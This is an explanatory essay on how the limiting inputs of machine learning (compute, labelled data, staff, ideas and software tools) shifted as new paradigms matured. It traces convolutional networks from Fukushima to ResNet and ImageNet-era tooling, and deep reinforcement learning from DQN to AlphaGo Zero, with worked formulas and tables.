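# How Bottlenecks Shift as New Machine Learning Paradigms Mature

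## What paradigms, bottlenecks and maturity mean

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs learn from examples or trial and error, rather than following rules that a programmer wrote. Researchers have tried many approaches since the 1950s, and most of those that later mattered worked badly at first. They needed more computation than the machines of the time could do, more examples than anyone had collected, or so much hand-tuning that only their inventors could get them to run. Some took a few years to become ordinary tools, and others took decades.

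Forecasters want to know whether a learning method that appeared today would take as long to become useful as earlier ones did. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* argues briefly that it would not. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, dates from 2017, and ChatGPT, its first commercial success, followed five years later. According to the argument, most of those years went into scaling up, and the big computing clusters now exist, so a laboratory could quickly give a method invented in 2030 all the computing power it needs. This works if scale was the main thing the transformer lacked and the next method lacks the same thing. Neither is obvious, because a method can also lack data or people who know how to use it, which more computing power would not provide.

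### Paradigms and milestones

A paradigm is a family of learning methods that share a training signal or a core architecture. The training signal indicates how well the system did, and the architecture is the layout of its calculations. Examples include predicting the next word with transformers and sorting photographs with a layered network that learns from labelled pictures.

How finely to divide machine learning into paradigms is partly a matter of taste. *Machine Learning Eras and their Bottlenecks* counts three eras, about one per decade: simple learners on top of hand-designed features in the 2000s, deep networks trained on labelled data in the 2010s, and transformers trained on unlabelled data in the 2020s. Astral Codex Ten lists six landmarks since the 1950s, and two of them (chatbots that learn from human feedback, in 2022, and models that reason at length before they answer, in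 2024) fall inside the essay's last era. The choice affects the forecast because a paradigm that develops out of an earlier one starts with the chips, software and trained people the earlier one already had. A fine-grained list will therefore contain many "new paradigms" that seem to mature fast.

The incumbent is the established method that a new paradigm has to beat. In spam filtering, the incumbent was once a list of rules that an administrator wrote by hand, such as blocking any message that contained certain phrases. A new paradigm starts with a *proposal*, such as a published idea for a filter that learns from messages users have marked as junk. The *working demonstration* comes when the filter correctly sorts a few hundred of the inventor's own messages. The *breakthrough* comes when it beats the rule list on a task that people care about, in this case filtering a mail provider's real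 traffic. *Routine use* begins when an office administrator with no training in statistics can install the filter from a standard package and expect it to work.

A method is mature once it is in routine use or, as a contributor to the forum thread *Any changes to your median timeline until AGI* puts it, once it joins "the standard toolbox of workhorse ML algorithms". A mature method may still have faults, and people may still be improving it.

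Time to maturity is counted from some earlier milestone, and the choice of milestone can affect the result more than anything else. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026) starts the history of language models with the first computational models of neurons in 1943. A recognisably modern artificial neuron followed in 1960, neural networks overtook conventional vision programs in 2012, and large language models came about a decade later. He calls this sixty years of research. Astral Codex Ten starts at the transformer and counts five years to roughly the same product.

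### How a neural network learns, and what it needs

Most of the paradigms that matter today train neural networks. A network consists of layers of simple processing nodes. Each connection between nodes has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one node affects the next. Training makes many small corrections to these weights.

Take a network that should tell cats from dogs. The training program feeds in a photograph of a cat, and the layers turn the pixels into an output: 70% dog, 30% cat. A formula converts the gap between that output and the right answer into a single number, the loss. The program then works out, for every weight, whether a slightly higher or lower value would have reduced the loss, and shifts the weight a little in the better direction:

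new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the loss

If a weight is 0.50, the slope is 0.2 and the step size is 0.1, the new weight is 0.48. The process then repeats with the next photograph. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that an image network's early layers may learn to detect edges and its deeper layers to detect faces or whole objects, although nobody programmed those features in.

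Compute is the arithmetic that all this takes, and researchers count it in floating-point operations, or FLOP. In pretraining, the first stage, a model learns from billions or trillions of raw examples. For the largest models, this occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Laboratories also need compute for experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used 10% of its research and development compute in 2024 for final training runs and 90% for experiments. A laboratory that is short of compute can therefore run fewer experiments, as well as being limited to smaller models.

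Data are the examples a system learns from or, if it learns by trial and reward, the tasks it practises on. Some data are already on the internet, and some take a lot of human work to produce. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes pretraining as requiring a lot of compute and data, and post-training (the later stage that fits a model to particular uses) as requiring moderate compute but a lot of labour. So a single product can have different scarce inputs at different stages of development.

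Tooling is the software that makes a method quick to try and run. Modern frameworks calculate the slopes in the formula above automatically. Without these frameworks, researchers would have to redo the calculus and the code each time they changed the network.

A team uses ideas to decide which experiments to run, but good judgement about those ideas may be scarcer than the ideas themselves. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a set of interviews, two participants thought that AI systems could produce ideas fairly easily and that sorting the good from the bad was harder.

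That sorting depends on evaluation, the tests that show whether a change helped. Evaluation is easy to overlook as an input because it often takes few resources. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", in which test scores do not reliably predict how a system performs in real use. A team with a poor test can use up its compute and its staff's time on changes that improve only the score.

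### The limiting-input model

The simplest model of a bottleneck is a minimum:

progress = min(what compute allows, what data allow, what staff allow)

Staff here means the people who have the ideas, build the tools and judge the results. Economists call the rule a Leontief production function, and agronomists call it the law of the minimum, under which the scarcest nutrient limits how much a crop grows, however plentiful the others are.

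Suppose a laboratory has enough compute for 10 useful experiments a week, enough data for 4 and enough staff for 6. It can run only 4. Buying more chips would not raise that number, and tripling the data would raise it only to 6, because staff would then be the limit.

| Situation | Compute permits | Data permit | Staff permit | Experiments per week | Bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10 | 4 | 6 | 4 | Data |
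| After tripling the data | 10 | 12 | 6 | 6 | Staff |
| After also doubling the staff | 10 | 12 | 12 | 10 | Compute |

Tripling the data increased progress by only half, and enough data for 6 experiments would have had the same effect. The rest goes unused until the laboratory hires more staff. A forecaster who saw only this first step might conclude that data drive progress, and would then mispredict the next step.

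A bottleneck is the input whose increase would speed progress most at a given time, while increases in the others would do little. Economists can measure this with an elasticity, the percentage by which output rises when one input alone rises by one percent. At the start of the example, the elasticity is 1 for data and 0 for the other two inputs.

A definition of a bottleneck should specify whom it constrains as well as when. For *Resource Democratization*, Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues (2024) surveyed more than 500 AI researchers in the United States in 2022. If their project's budget doubled, 52% said they would spend first on people, and only about a fifth chose compute. But 59% strongly agreed that compute had driven AI progress as a whole over the previous decade, more than for any other factor. These answers need not contradict each other, because the first question was about the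 respondents' own projects and the second was about the whole field.

The typical project in the survey was academic, and such a project can run short of students long before it runs short of chips. The field's most prominent results, however, may come from the few groups at the limit of available compute. The survey's heaviest users of compute worried most about getting more. The survey predates ChatGPT, so its percentages are out of date. In the 2026 interviews, compute came up as a limiting factor in 11 conversations and data in five.

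### Where the model is too strict

The minimum rule assumes that no input can substitute for another. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) gives one reason to doubt this. Its survey asked researchers how much slower AI would have advanced over the previous ten years if the field had had only half of a given input. Under a strict minimum rule, only halving the scarce input should slow progress much. Respondents thought that a smaller fall in the cost of computing would have slowed it most, but they expected substantial losses from every input. This could mean that the inputs partly replace one another, or that the bottleneck moved during the decade, so that each input was the scarce one at some point. Some respondents also seem to have misread the question.

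Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the replacement directly, for research staff and research compute. Staff can save compute by designing experiments with more care, or by trying an idea on a small model first. Sceptics answer that somebody eventually has to test the idea in an expensive run. The standard formula for such cases is

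F = [γK^r + (1 − γ)L^r]^(1/r), with r = (σ − 1)/σ

where F is effective research effort, K is compute, L is staff and γ is the weight on compute. Everything turns on σ, the elasticity of substitution. As σ falls towards 0, the formula becomes the minimum rule. When σ is above 1, plenty of one input makes up for much of a shortage in the other.

In the second row of the table, there is enough compute for 10 experiments but only enough staff for 6. If we ignore data, doubling the compute leaves the rate at 6 under the minimum rule. With σ at 2.58 and equal weights on compute and staff, the same doubling raises effective effort from about 7.9 to about 12.2.

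The figure of 2.58 is Whitfill and Wu's first estimate. It uses 27 observations from four laboratories (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) between 2014 and 2024 to measure how the ratio of compute to staff changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages. The ratio changed a lot, which suggests easy substitution. They then measured compute as the number of experiments near the size of the best current models that a laboratory could run. With this measure, σ was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, which is consistent with the minimum rule. Arithmetic had become much cheaper over the decade, but experiments of that size had become more expensive because the best models had grown.

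Neither estimate is strong evidence. Lacking better data, Whitfill and Wu assume that research compute is always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate for the same company and year in which experiments used nine times as much compute as final runs, perhaps because the two sources define research and training differently. A wrong ratio wouldn't matter if the true ratio stayed constant, but if it changed over time, both estimates could be off, the second one badly, because it effectively assumes that the number of frontier experiments never changed. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. Even so, the minimum rule is more plausible when compute is measured in full-sized experiments than when it is measured in raw FLOP.

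The rule also assumes a fixed list of inputs, but a new paradigm can remove one. *Machine Learning Eras and their Bottlenecks* emphasizes this. In the 2000s, the quality of hand-designed features limited performance, and deep learning removed the need for them. Labelled data then became the limit, until researchers switched to objectives that need no labels, such as predicting the next word. The essay concludes that an era ends only when somebody sidesteps its bottleneck, never when people widen it. Two transitions are weak evidence for "never". The scaling-up that followed the transformer also widened a bottleneck within a single era, so the claim at best describes how one paradigm replaces another and explains little about how a paradigm matures.

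### Maturity and adoption

A mature method can still take a long time to change how people work. Brooks separates four time scales that he thinks forecasters confuse. In his account, a new research idea needs ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration. Hype follows its own, faster schedule. Going from a well-engineered product to mass use takes 20 years or more for software and longer for hardware. For example, Brooks first heard a talk about a car driving itself on a freeway near Munich in 1987, and in 2026 Waymo, the leading American operator, has a licence for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco. Reshaping the economy takes more than 50 years of deployment at scale.

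These are rules of thumb from one experienced observer, Brooks, who picked the examples himself, and at least one recent case fits them poorly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts almost a billion people using general-purpose AI systems in their daily lives about three years after ChatGPT's launch. But the step Brooks describes as slow is businesses rebuilding their practices around new software, and a large number of users doesn't show that this has happened.

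The forecasting question concerns the earlier period, from an idea's publication until a non-specialist can apply it with standard tools. This period covers Brooks's first scale and the "gold rush" he places just after it, when major variations on the idea appear about every six months. It ends well before banks or hospitals reorganise any of their work around the method.

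## Convolutional networks for image recognition, 1980 to the late 2010s

A convolutional network is a neural network that applies the same small pattern detectors everywhere in an image. The engineer Kunihiko Fukushima published the basic layout in 1980. The method was in commercial use within about fifteen years, but then lost most of its following. It recovered only when fast chips and a very large set of labelled photographs became available at about the same time. By the late 2010s, a programmer with no research training could download a convolutional network and adapt it to a new set of photographs.

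### Convolution and weight sharing

Earlier networks for recognising shapes treated a letter A in the corner of an image and the same A in the centre as two different patterns. Fukushima (1980), in *Neocognitron*, dealt with this by alternating two kinds of layer, an arrangement he took from a model of the visual cortex. Each cell in the first kind detects one feature, such as a corner, at one place. A cell in the second kind responds when any of several neighbouring detectors of that feature does, so the feature can shift a little without changing the result. After three such pairs of layers, one cell responded to a given digit wherever it appeared.

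All the detectors for one feature use the same weights, which is the central idea of a convolutional network. The program slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the image. At each position it multiplies every weight by the pixel underneath and adds up the products:

output(i, j) = Σ w(a, b) × pixel(i + a, j + b), summed over all positions (a, b) in the filter

This sliding operation is the convolution. Suppose every row of a 3 × 3 filter is (1, 0, −1), and bright pixels are 1 and dark pixels are 0. Over a uniformly bright patch, each row gives 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, so the output is 0. Over a patch whose rows are (1, 1, 0), bright on the left and dark on the right, each row gives 1, so the output is 3. The filter therefore detects vertical edges of this kind, and the grid of outputs, called a feature map, shows where they are. Later layers slide their own filters over these maps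 to detect combinations of edges.

Sharing weights greatly reduces the number of values a network has to learn. In a digit reader from 1989, one feature map has 576 nodes, each connected to a 5 × 5 patch of the image. The nodes share 25 weights and a constant, so the network learns 26 values for this map instead of the 14,976 it would need if each node had its own.

Fukushima's network learned without labels. Each time he showed it a pattern, the program picked the cells that responded most strongly and strengthened their active connections. The network could tell the digits 0 to 4 apart after seeing each of them 20 times. With all ten digits, it worked only if he tuned the settings carefully. He expected more feature maps to solve this, but his computer did not have enough memory for him to try.

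### Backpropagation

A network that learns without labels groups images by similarity, and these groups may not be the ones its user wants. To learn from labelled examples, a network with several layers needs the slope of the loss with respect to every weight, including weights far from the output. Backpropagation calculates these slopes layer by layer, from the last layer to the first.

The smallest useful example has two weights in a row. The input is 2, the first weight is 0.5 and the second is 3, so the middle node has the value 1 and the output is 3. The right answer is 4. If the loss is the squared gap, it equals (3 − 4)² = 1. The program then works backwards:

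1. slope for the output: 2 × (3 − 4) = −2
2. slope for the second weight: −2 × 1 (the value of the middle node) = −2
3. slope for the middle node: −2 × 3 (the second weight) = −6
4. slope for the first weight: −6 × 2 (the input) = −12

With a step size of 0.01, the weights become 0.62 and 3.02, and the output rises from 3 to about 3.74. The third line is why the method takes little computation. The calculation for the first weight needs only that −6, however many layers lie between the weight and the output, so one backward pass gives the slopes for all the weights. Changing each weight in turn and rerunning the whole network would be impractical with thousands of weights.

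Paul Werbos described a version of backpropagation in 1974 and Seppo Linnainmaa another in 1976, but it became popular only after a 1986 paper by David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams. LeCun (2019), in *Deep Learning Hardware*, attributes the delay partly to hardware. Backpropagation uses slopes, which require nodes with graded outputs. Those nodes need multiplication, which was slow, so researchers used nodes that were either on or off and needed only addition. In his account, graded nodes became practical when workstations approached a million multiply-and-add operations per second. If he is right, a shortage of compute delayed the development of the idea as well as its use.

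### The digit readers and the long niche

Yann LeCun joined Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, in 1988 and combined Fukushima's layout with backpropagation. *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network* (Le Cun, Boser and colleagues, 1989) reports training the resulting network on 7,291 handwritten digits from envelopes that had passed through the Buffalo post office, plus 2,549 printed digits. The network had 98,442 connections but only 2,578 separate values to learn, because of weight sharing. Training took three days on a Sun workstation.

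The system misread 3.4% of the test digits. To get only 1% wrong, it had to refuse 9% of handwritten digits, which the team measured because a post office would rather send doubtful cases to a human sorter. The 9% figure is optimistic because the team set the cut-off using the test digits themselves. About half of the remaining misreadings occurred because an earlier program had separated the digits badly.

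Convolutional networks were in commercial use by 1998. *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998) described a cheque reader that processed several million cheques a day, and LeCun later said it read 10% to 20% of all American bank cheques. But most machine learning researchers had already lost interest. The networks did poorly when others tried them on larger and more complex images, and many researchers moved to support vector machines, which were mathematically tidier and usually worked on features designed by hand.

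LeCun gives three reasons for the decline. Large labelled collections existed for only a few tasks, such as handwriting and speech. A typical research workstation performed about 10 million operations a second, so even a simple network for recognizing digits could take weeks to train. Anyone who wanted to try the method also had to write the software from scratch. LeCun and Léon Bottou had started building their own simulator in 1987, but it became open source only in 2002, when few people still wanted it.

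Speed alone would not have been enough. Bell Laboratories built a chip called ANNA that could run a convolutional network about 500 times faster than the best workstations of the time. It came close to commercial use in reading envelopes and cheques, but the company dropped it in favour of software on ordinary signal-processing chips. LeCun's explanation is that such special-purpose chips were too inflexible and too hard to bring to market. His history is a participant's account and leaves open how much of the decline was due to fashion, but fashion did play some part. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton recall, in a prologue to the 2017 reprint of *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012), that a leading vision conference rejected a paper by LeCun's group on the grounds that it used neural networks and so gave no insight into how to design a vision system.

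### Graphics processors

Chips designed for video games relieved the shortage of compute. A graphics processor, or GPU, contains hundreds of small calculating units that draw different parts of the screen at once. Convolutions suit GPUs well because a GPU can apply the same filter at thousands of positions in parallel. In 2006 the chip maker Nvidia released CUDA, a platform for running other kinds of program on its GPUs. According to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, Nvidia intended CUDA for scientific uses such as weather simulation, and downloads fell for three years after 2009. Sara Hooker later described neural networks as winning the "hardware lottery" because they happened to suit the available hardware.

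In *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors* (2009), Rajat Raina, Anand Madhavan and Andrew Ng reported that their GPU program ran up to 70 times faster than one on a dual-core CPU. It cut the time needed to train a network with 100 million weights from several weeks to about a day.

In 2010, Dan Cireşan and colleagues at IDSIA, a Swiss laboratory, used GPUs to train a network without convolution on handwritten digits that they had stretched and rotated to create more examples. The network's error rate of 0.35% was the lowest yet on the standard test. By 2012, their convolutional networks misread about half as many German traffic signs as human volunteers did.

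Compute had been the main limit for recognizing digits. Faster chips were enough to set a record with a learning rule from the 1980s and labelled examples from the 1990s. A shortage of labelled examples held back the recognition of everyday objects in photographs.

### ImageNet

In the mid-2000s, a typical labelled image collection held tens of thousands of pictures. Fei-Fei Li, a computer vision researcher who had built one with 9,000 images in 101 categories, wanted a collection that covered most kinds of objects people encounter. She started it at Princeton in 2007 against the advice of some colleagues. Labelled data was scarce partly because few researchers were willing to collect it. *In the hallways of Princeton, a fascination with the human mind* (Schwarz, 2025) quotes Olga Russakovsky, who later worked on the project, on the reason: "Prestige comes from building models".

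Li and Krishna (2022), in *Searching for Computer Vision North Stars*, explain how the team built the collection, which they called ImageNet:

- They took their categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy, and ended up with 21,841 of them.
- They searched the internet for pictures of each category. A search for "German shepherd" mostly returned neatly centred portraits, so they added phrases such as "in the kitchen", more general and more specific terms, and translations into other languages.
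- They paid people to check whether each picture showed what the search term claimed.

Labeling the images nearly stopped the ImageNet project. Fei-Fei Li and her student Jia Deng calculated that Princeton undergraduates would need more than 18 years to do it. They instead used Mechanical Turk, a website Amazon had recently opened for hiring people to do small online tasks. About 50,000 workers from 167 countries finished the job in two years. Understanding AI reports that three people looked at each image. The finished dataset had about 15 million images.

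From 2010 the team also ran an annual competition on a subset of roughly 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories. The usual score was top-5 error, the share of test images whose correct label was not among the program's five best guesses. Support vector machines won in 2010 and 2011, but the second winner barely improved on the first. Li began to wonder whether the collection was too much for existing algorithms.

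During these two years, the incumbent method gained little from abundant labelled images, while the groups with GPU-trained networks had mostly worked on digits and other small images. More data helped a great deal only once a team used a method that could make use of it. ImageNet's contribution is hard to attribute to labels alone, because the competition also gave the field a common test.

### AlexNet

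In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto submitted the first entry to combine a deep convolutional network, GPUs and ImageNet. The network, soon known as AlexNet, had five convolutional layers followed by three layers in which every node connects to every node in the previous layer. It had 60 million weights. LeCun's 1998 document reader had 60,000 weights in seven layers, so AlexNet had a thousand times as many weights but only one more layer.

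Krizhevsky trained AlexNet on two Nvidia GTX 580 gaming cards with 3 gigabytes of memory each. The network did not fit on one card, so he put half of it on each and let the halves exchange results only at certain layers. Training took five to six days and made about 90 passes through the 1.2 million images.

The entry had a top-5 error of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up, so its accuracy was about 11 percentage points higher. Li and Krishna describe AlexNet's accuracy as 41% higher, but that figure is the reduction in error. The entry averaged the predictions of seven networks, two of which had first been trained on the full ImageNet collection. The runner-up also averaged several classifiers, so the comparison is reasonably fair, and a single AlexNet, with an error of 18.2%, would still have won easily.

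By then, data and compute were both close to being the limit. The Toronto team wrote that the network's size was limited by GPU memory and by how long they were willing to train it. They also had trouble with overfitting, in which a network memorises its training images and does badly on new ones. To reduce it, they trained on shifted and mirrored crops, which multiplied the number of distinct training images by 2,048, though the copies were very similar to one another. They also used dropout, which switches off a random half of the nodes in certain layers at each training step so that no node can rely on particular others. They expected faster GPUs and bigger datasets to improve the results without any new idea. In the 2017 reprint, they call the labelled dataset "the essential missing ingredient". That is generous, given the years they had spent on the other ingredients, but the work they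 did to get more out of their data supports it.

### Why deeper networks trained worse

AlexNet's depth mattered, since removing any one of its middle layers lowered the accuracy of its top predictions by about 2 percentage points. Researchers next tried adding layers, but beyond a certain point this made networks less accurate.

One already familiar cause was that backpropagation multiplies slopes together as it moves towards the input. Traditional nodes squeeze their output into a fixed range with an S-shaped curve, and the slope of the common version never exceeds 0.25. Across ten layers, the product of these slopes is at most 0.25¹⁰, less than one millionth, so the early layers hardly learn unless large weights compensate. AlexNet used rectified linear units, which output max(0, x). Their slope is 1 for any positive input, so it does not shrink the product. In the team's test on a small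 network, rectified units reached a preset training error six times faster than the traditional kind.

Another obstacle was that as the weights of one layer changed during training, so did the range of values that the next layer received. In *Batch Normalization* (2015), Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy rescaled these values to a standard average and spread at every training step. With this change, an image network reached the same accuracy in one-fourteenth as many steps.

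Very deep networks still performed poorly. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015), Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft reported that, on a collection of small images, a network with 56 layers had a higher error than one with 20, on both the training images and new ones. Overfitting would have lowered the training error, so it was not the cause. The deeper network could in principle have matched the shallower one exactly if its extra layers had passed their input through unchanged, but training failed to find a solution that good.

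Their remedy was to make passing the input through the default. A residual connection carries the input of a block of layers around the block and adds it to the result:

output = F(x) + x

Here x is the input and F is what the layers in the block calculate. If the best thing a block can do is nothing, training only has to push F towards zero. The connection adds almost no computation. He and colleagues compared networks with and without it on ImageNet, this time counting only the first guess:

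| Layers | Error without residual connections | Error with residual connections |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 27.94% | 27.88% |
| 34 | 28.54% | 25.03% |

The shortcut connections made almost no difference to the error at 18 layers. Increasing the depth to 34 layers slightly raised the error of plain networks but clearly lowered it in networks with the connections. An ensemble of residual networks, some with 152 layers, won the 2015 ImageNet competition with a top-5 error of 3.57%. It is less certain why the deeper plain networks did worse. They already used batch normalisation, and their gradients had not vanished, so He and colleagues could only conjecture that these networks learned extremely slowly.

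For these few years, the bottleneck was a missing idea, since more chips or labels would not have made the plain 34-layer network better than the 18-layer one. The team also trained a 1,202-layer residual network on the small-image collection's 50,000 training images. It fitted those images almost perfectly but had an error of 7.93% on new ones, compared with 6.43% for a 110-layer network. They suspected overfitting, which would mean that data had again become the limit.

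### From custom code to standard tools

Krizhevsky wrote his own GPU code for AlexNet and published it. Few researchers could have done the same, but frameworks soon made writing such code unnecessary. Theano, from the University of Montreal, was already available. Its users wrote a model as a set of formulas, and Theano computed the gradients and generated the GPU code. Caffe, which Yangqing Jia and colleagues at Berkeley released soon after AlexNet, let users describe a network in a text file and download networks that others had trained. Google's TensorFlow (2015) could run the same model on a server cluster or a phone. Facebook's PyTorch (2017) ran models line by line as ordinary Python code, which made bugs much easier to find.

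LeCun concludes that wide adoption requires both good results and simple open-source software. He notes that convolutional networks had set records in tasks such as pedestrian detection before 2012, but vision researchers largely ignored them. Almost everyone in the field switched to them within two years of AlexNet, whose code was public. However, AlexNet also won a public contest by a huge margin, so this history does not show how much the margin and the code each contributed to the switch.

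Downloaded networks also reduced the need for labels. The features a network learns from ImageNet help it classify other photographs too, so a user with a few thousand of their own pictures can retrain the last layers and get a useful classifier. This brought convolutional networks into routine use in about 2015 to 2017. Maturity took three to five years if counted from AlexNet, as some forecasters do, but more than 25 years if counted from the digit reader of 1989.

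Training time rose at first because networks grew faster than chips improved. Karen Simonyan and Andrew Zisserman's 19-layer network of 2014 took two to three weeks to train on four GPUs. In *Accurate, Large Minibatch SGD* (2017), Priya Goyal and colleagues at Facebook reduced training time by spreading the work across 256 GPUs. Each GPU calculated gradients for 32 images, and the system averaged them before changing the weights. Because each step now used 8,192 images, the network took far fewer steps in each pass through the data. To compensate, the team made the step size 32 times larger, in proportion to the increase in batch size, and raised it gradually over the first few passes. A 50-layer residual network finished training in one hour with an error of 23.74%, compared with 23.60% for the same network trained with small batches.

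In 2018 a team from fast.ai, a teaching organisation, trained a network to a similar standard in 18 minutes on rented machines, for about $40. In 2019 Masafumi Yamazaki and colleagues at Fujitsu cut the time to 74.7 seconds, using 2,048 GPUs.

Much of this gain came from using more chips at once. AlexNet's training run took roughly 260 GPU-hours and Goyal's took 256, although the newer chips were far faster and the newer network did more arithmetic per image. Elapsed time often matters most to researchers, because someone who gets an answer in an hour can try several ideas in a day.

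### Labels as the next limit

By the end of the decade, computers and software could handle much larger training sets than people had labelled. In *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era* (2017), Chen Sun and colleagues at Google trained on 300 million images that a program had labelled, often wrongly. Accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of images, so each equal gain required multiplying the data by the same factor. Paying people to check every label would have been extremely expensive.

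Specialised images are even harder to label. Li and Krishna point out that Mechanical Turk workers cannot label a scan for tumours, and that the doctors who can are scarce and expensive. Researchers got around this limit by training models on something other than human labels. OpenAI's CLIP learned from 400 million pictures and their accompanying text on the internet. In 2021, it matched a standard 50-layer residual network on ImageNet without using any of ImageNet's labelled training images.

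In 2026, general-purpose AI models routinely recognise everyday objects in photographs, but specialist uses such as medical imaging still depend on scarce expert labels and careful testing.

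## Deep reinforcement learning in games, 2013 to 2019

Reinforcement learning (RL) does not need labelled examples. A program, called an agent, tries actions, receives a reward such as points in a game, and learns to act in ways that bring more reward. Deep RL uses a deep neural network to do this. Between 2013 and 2019, it advanced from playing simple Atari games to beating world champions at Go and at the team video game Dota 2. Very little of this skill carried over to tasks outside games, such as using a web browser, and researchers still disagree about why.

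### Value learning

Rewards often arrive long after the action that earned them. In the Atari game Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball at a wall of bricks, and the points come only when the ball hits a brick. Value learning handles the delay by estimating Q(s, a), the total future reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in situation s and plays well afterwards. These estimates should agree with one another. The value of an action now should equal the immediate reward plus the value of the best action in the situation that follows. This rule, the Bellman equation, gives the network a target to learn from:

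target = r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next situation, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there. The discount γ is slightly below 1, so later rewards count for less. Suppose moving the paddle left gives no immediate reward but leads to a situation whose best action has an estimated value of 10. With γ at 0.9, the target is 0.9 × 10 = 9. If the network's current estimate for moving left is 5, training raises it towards 9.

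Reinforcement learning with a neural network had already succeeded in the early 1990s, when Gerald Tesauro's TD-Gammon learned backgammon by playing against itself and reached the level of the best human players. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) recall in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* that early attempts to repeat this in chess, Go and checkers were less successful. Many researchers concluded that backgammon was a special case, perhaps because the dice make the program explore. Others showed that value learning with a neural network could diverge, which means that the estimates grow without limit instead of settling. Most of the field turned to simpler formulas with better convergence guarantees, usually applied to hand-designed features. Computers were also far slower then, but faster ones would not have prevented divergence, so the first bottleneck was stable training.

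### The deep Q-network

Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind, a London AI company, built the deep Q-network (DQN), a small convolutional network that took in the last four frames of an Atari game and output a Q value for every possible action. It borrowed a good deal from image recognition. The team reused the GPU convolution code from AlexNet, and cropped the screen to a square because that code required square input.

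Training a network on game frames in the order they occur causes two problems. Successive frames are nearly identical, so the network sees almost the same example many times in a row. The agent's actions also determine its next training examples. If it estimates that moving left is best, most of its new examples come from the left of the screen, which can keep it from correcting a wrong estimate.

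Experience replay, which Long-Ji Lin proposed in 1992, deals with both problems. The program stores each step of play (the situation, the action, the reward and the next situation) in a memory that holds the latest million steps. For each update it draws 32 stored steps at random, which mixes old behaviour with new and lets the network learn from the same step several times.

The other difficulty is that the network calculates its own targets. In the Breakout example, raising the first estimate from 5 to 6 may also raise the estimate for the next, similar-looking situation from 10 to 11. The target then rises from 9 to 9.9, so the estimate is hardly any closer to it. To prevent this, the program calculates the targets from an older copy of the network, called a target network, and updates the copy only at intervals. The 2013 formula already calculated targets from earlier weights held fixed,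 and DeepMind made the separate copy part of the version it published in *Nature* in 2015.

The 2013 network beat earlier learning methods on average score in all seven games tested, and beat an expert human in three. Training never diverged. In Breakout the network averaged 168 points against the human's 31, but in Seaquest, which rewards longer plans, it scored 1,705 against 28,010. The human had practised each game for about two hours, while the network trained on 10 million frames, at least 46 hours of play. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* reports that switching off replay made the 2015 version play much worse. These results did not prove that such training would always be stable, but it worked well enough for others to build on. *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015) improved scores in 41 of 49 games by replaying the more informative steps more often.

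### Self-play and tree search

Go was much harder than Atari because a player has to look many moves ahead and nobody had managed to write good rules for judging a position. DeepMind's AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves of human experts and then improved by playing against itself. In October 2015 it beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0. According to Silver (2016), people had thought this was at least a decade away. A stronger version, AlphaGo Lee, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in March 2016.

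AlphaGo Zero dispensed with the human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, started from a network with random weights. For any position, the network gives a probability p for each move and an estimate v of who will win. It improves by repeating four steps:

1. The program searches a tree of possible continuations. At each branch it follows the move with the highest Q + U. Q is the average result of earlier simulations through that move. U is a bonus proportional to P / (1 + N), where P is the network's probability for the move and N is the number of times the search has tried it.
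2. When the search reaches a new position, the network estimates who is winning, and the program updates the averages along the path.
3. After 1,600 such simulations, the program chooses its move according to how often the search visited each one.
4. When the game ends, training adjusts the network so that p moves closer to the search's choices and v moves closer to the actual result.

The bonus stops the search from settling on a move too soon. A move with P = 0.6 that the search has tried five times gets a bonus of 0.6/6 = 0.1, while an untried move with P = 0.2 gets 0.2. The search usually finds slightly better moves than the network would pick alone, so each game supplies examples that improve the network, and the improved network makes the next search stronger.

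| Training time | Playing strength |
|---|---|
| Start | Random moves |
| 3 hours | Greedy captures, like a human beginner |
| 19 hours | Grasp of territory and of which groups of stones can survive |
| Within 24 hours | Beats an identical network trained on human experts' games |
| 36 hours | Passes AlphaGo Lee, rated 3,739 |
| 72 hours | Beats AlphaGo Lee 100–0 |
| 40 days (a separate run with a larger network) | Rated 5,185; beats AlphaGo Master (4,858), a version that used human data, 89–11 |

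The ratings use the Elo scale, on which a player rated 200 points above an opponent wins about 75% of their games. World Economic Forum (2017) rates the best human player, Ke Jie, at about 3,700, which is close to AlphaGo Lee's rating. However, ratings from different groups of players are not strictly comparable.

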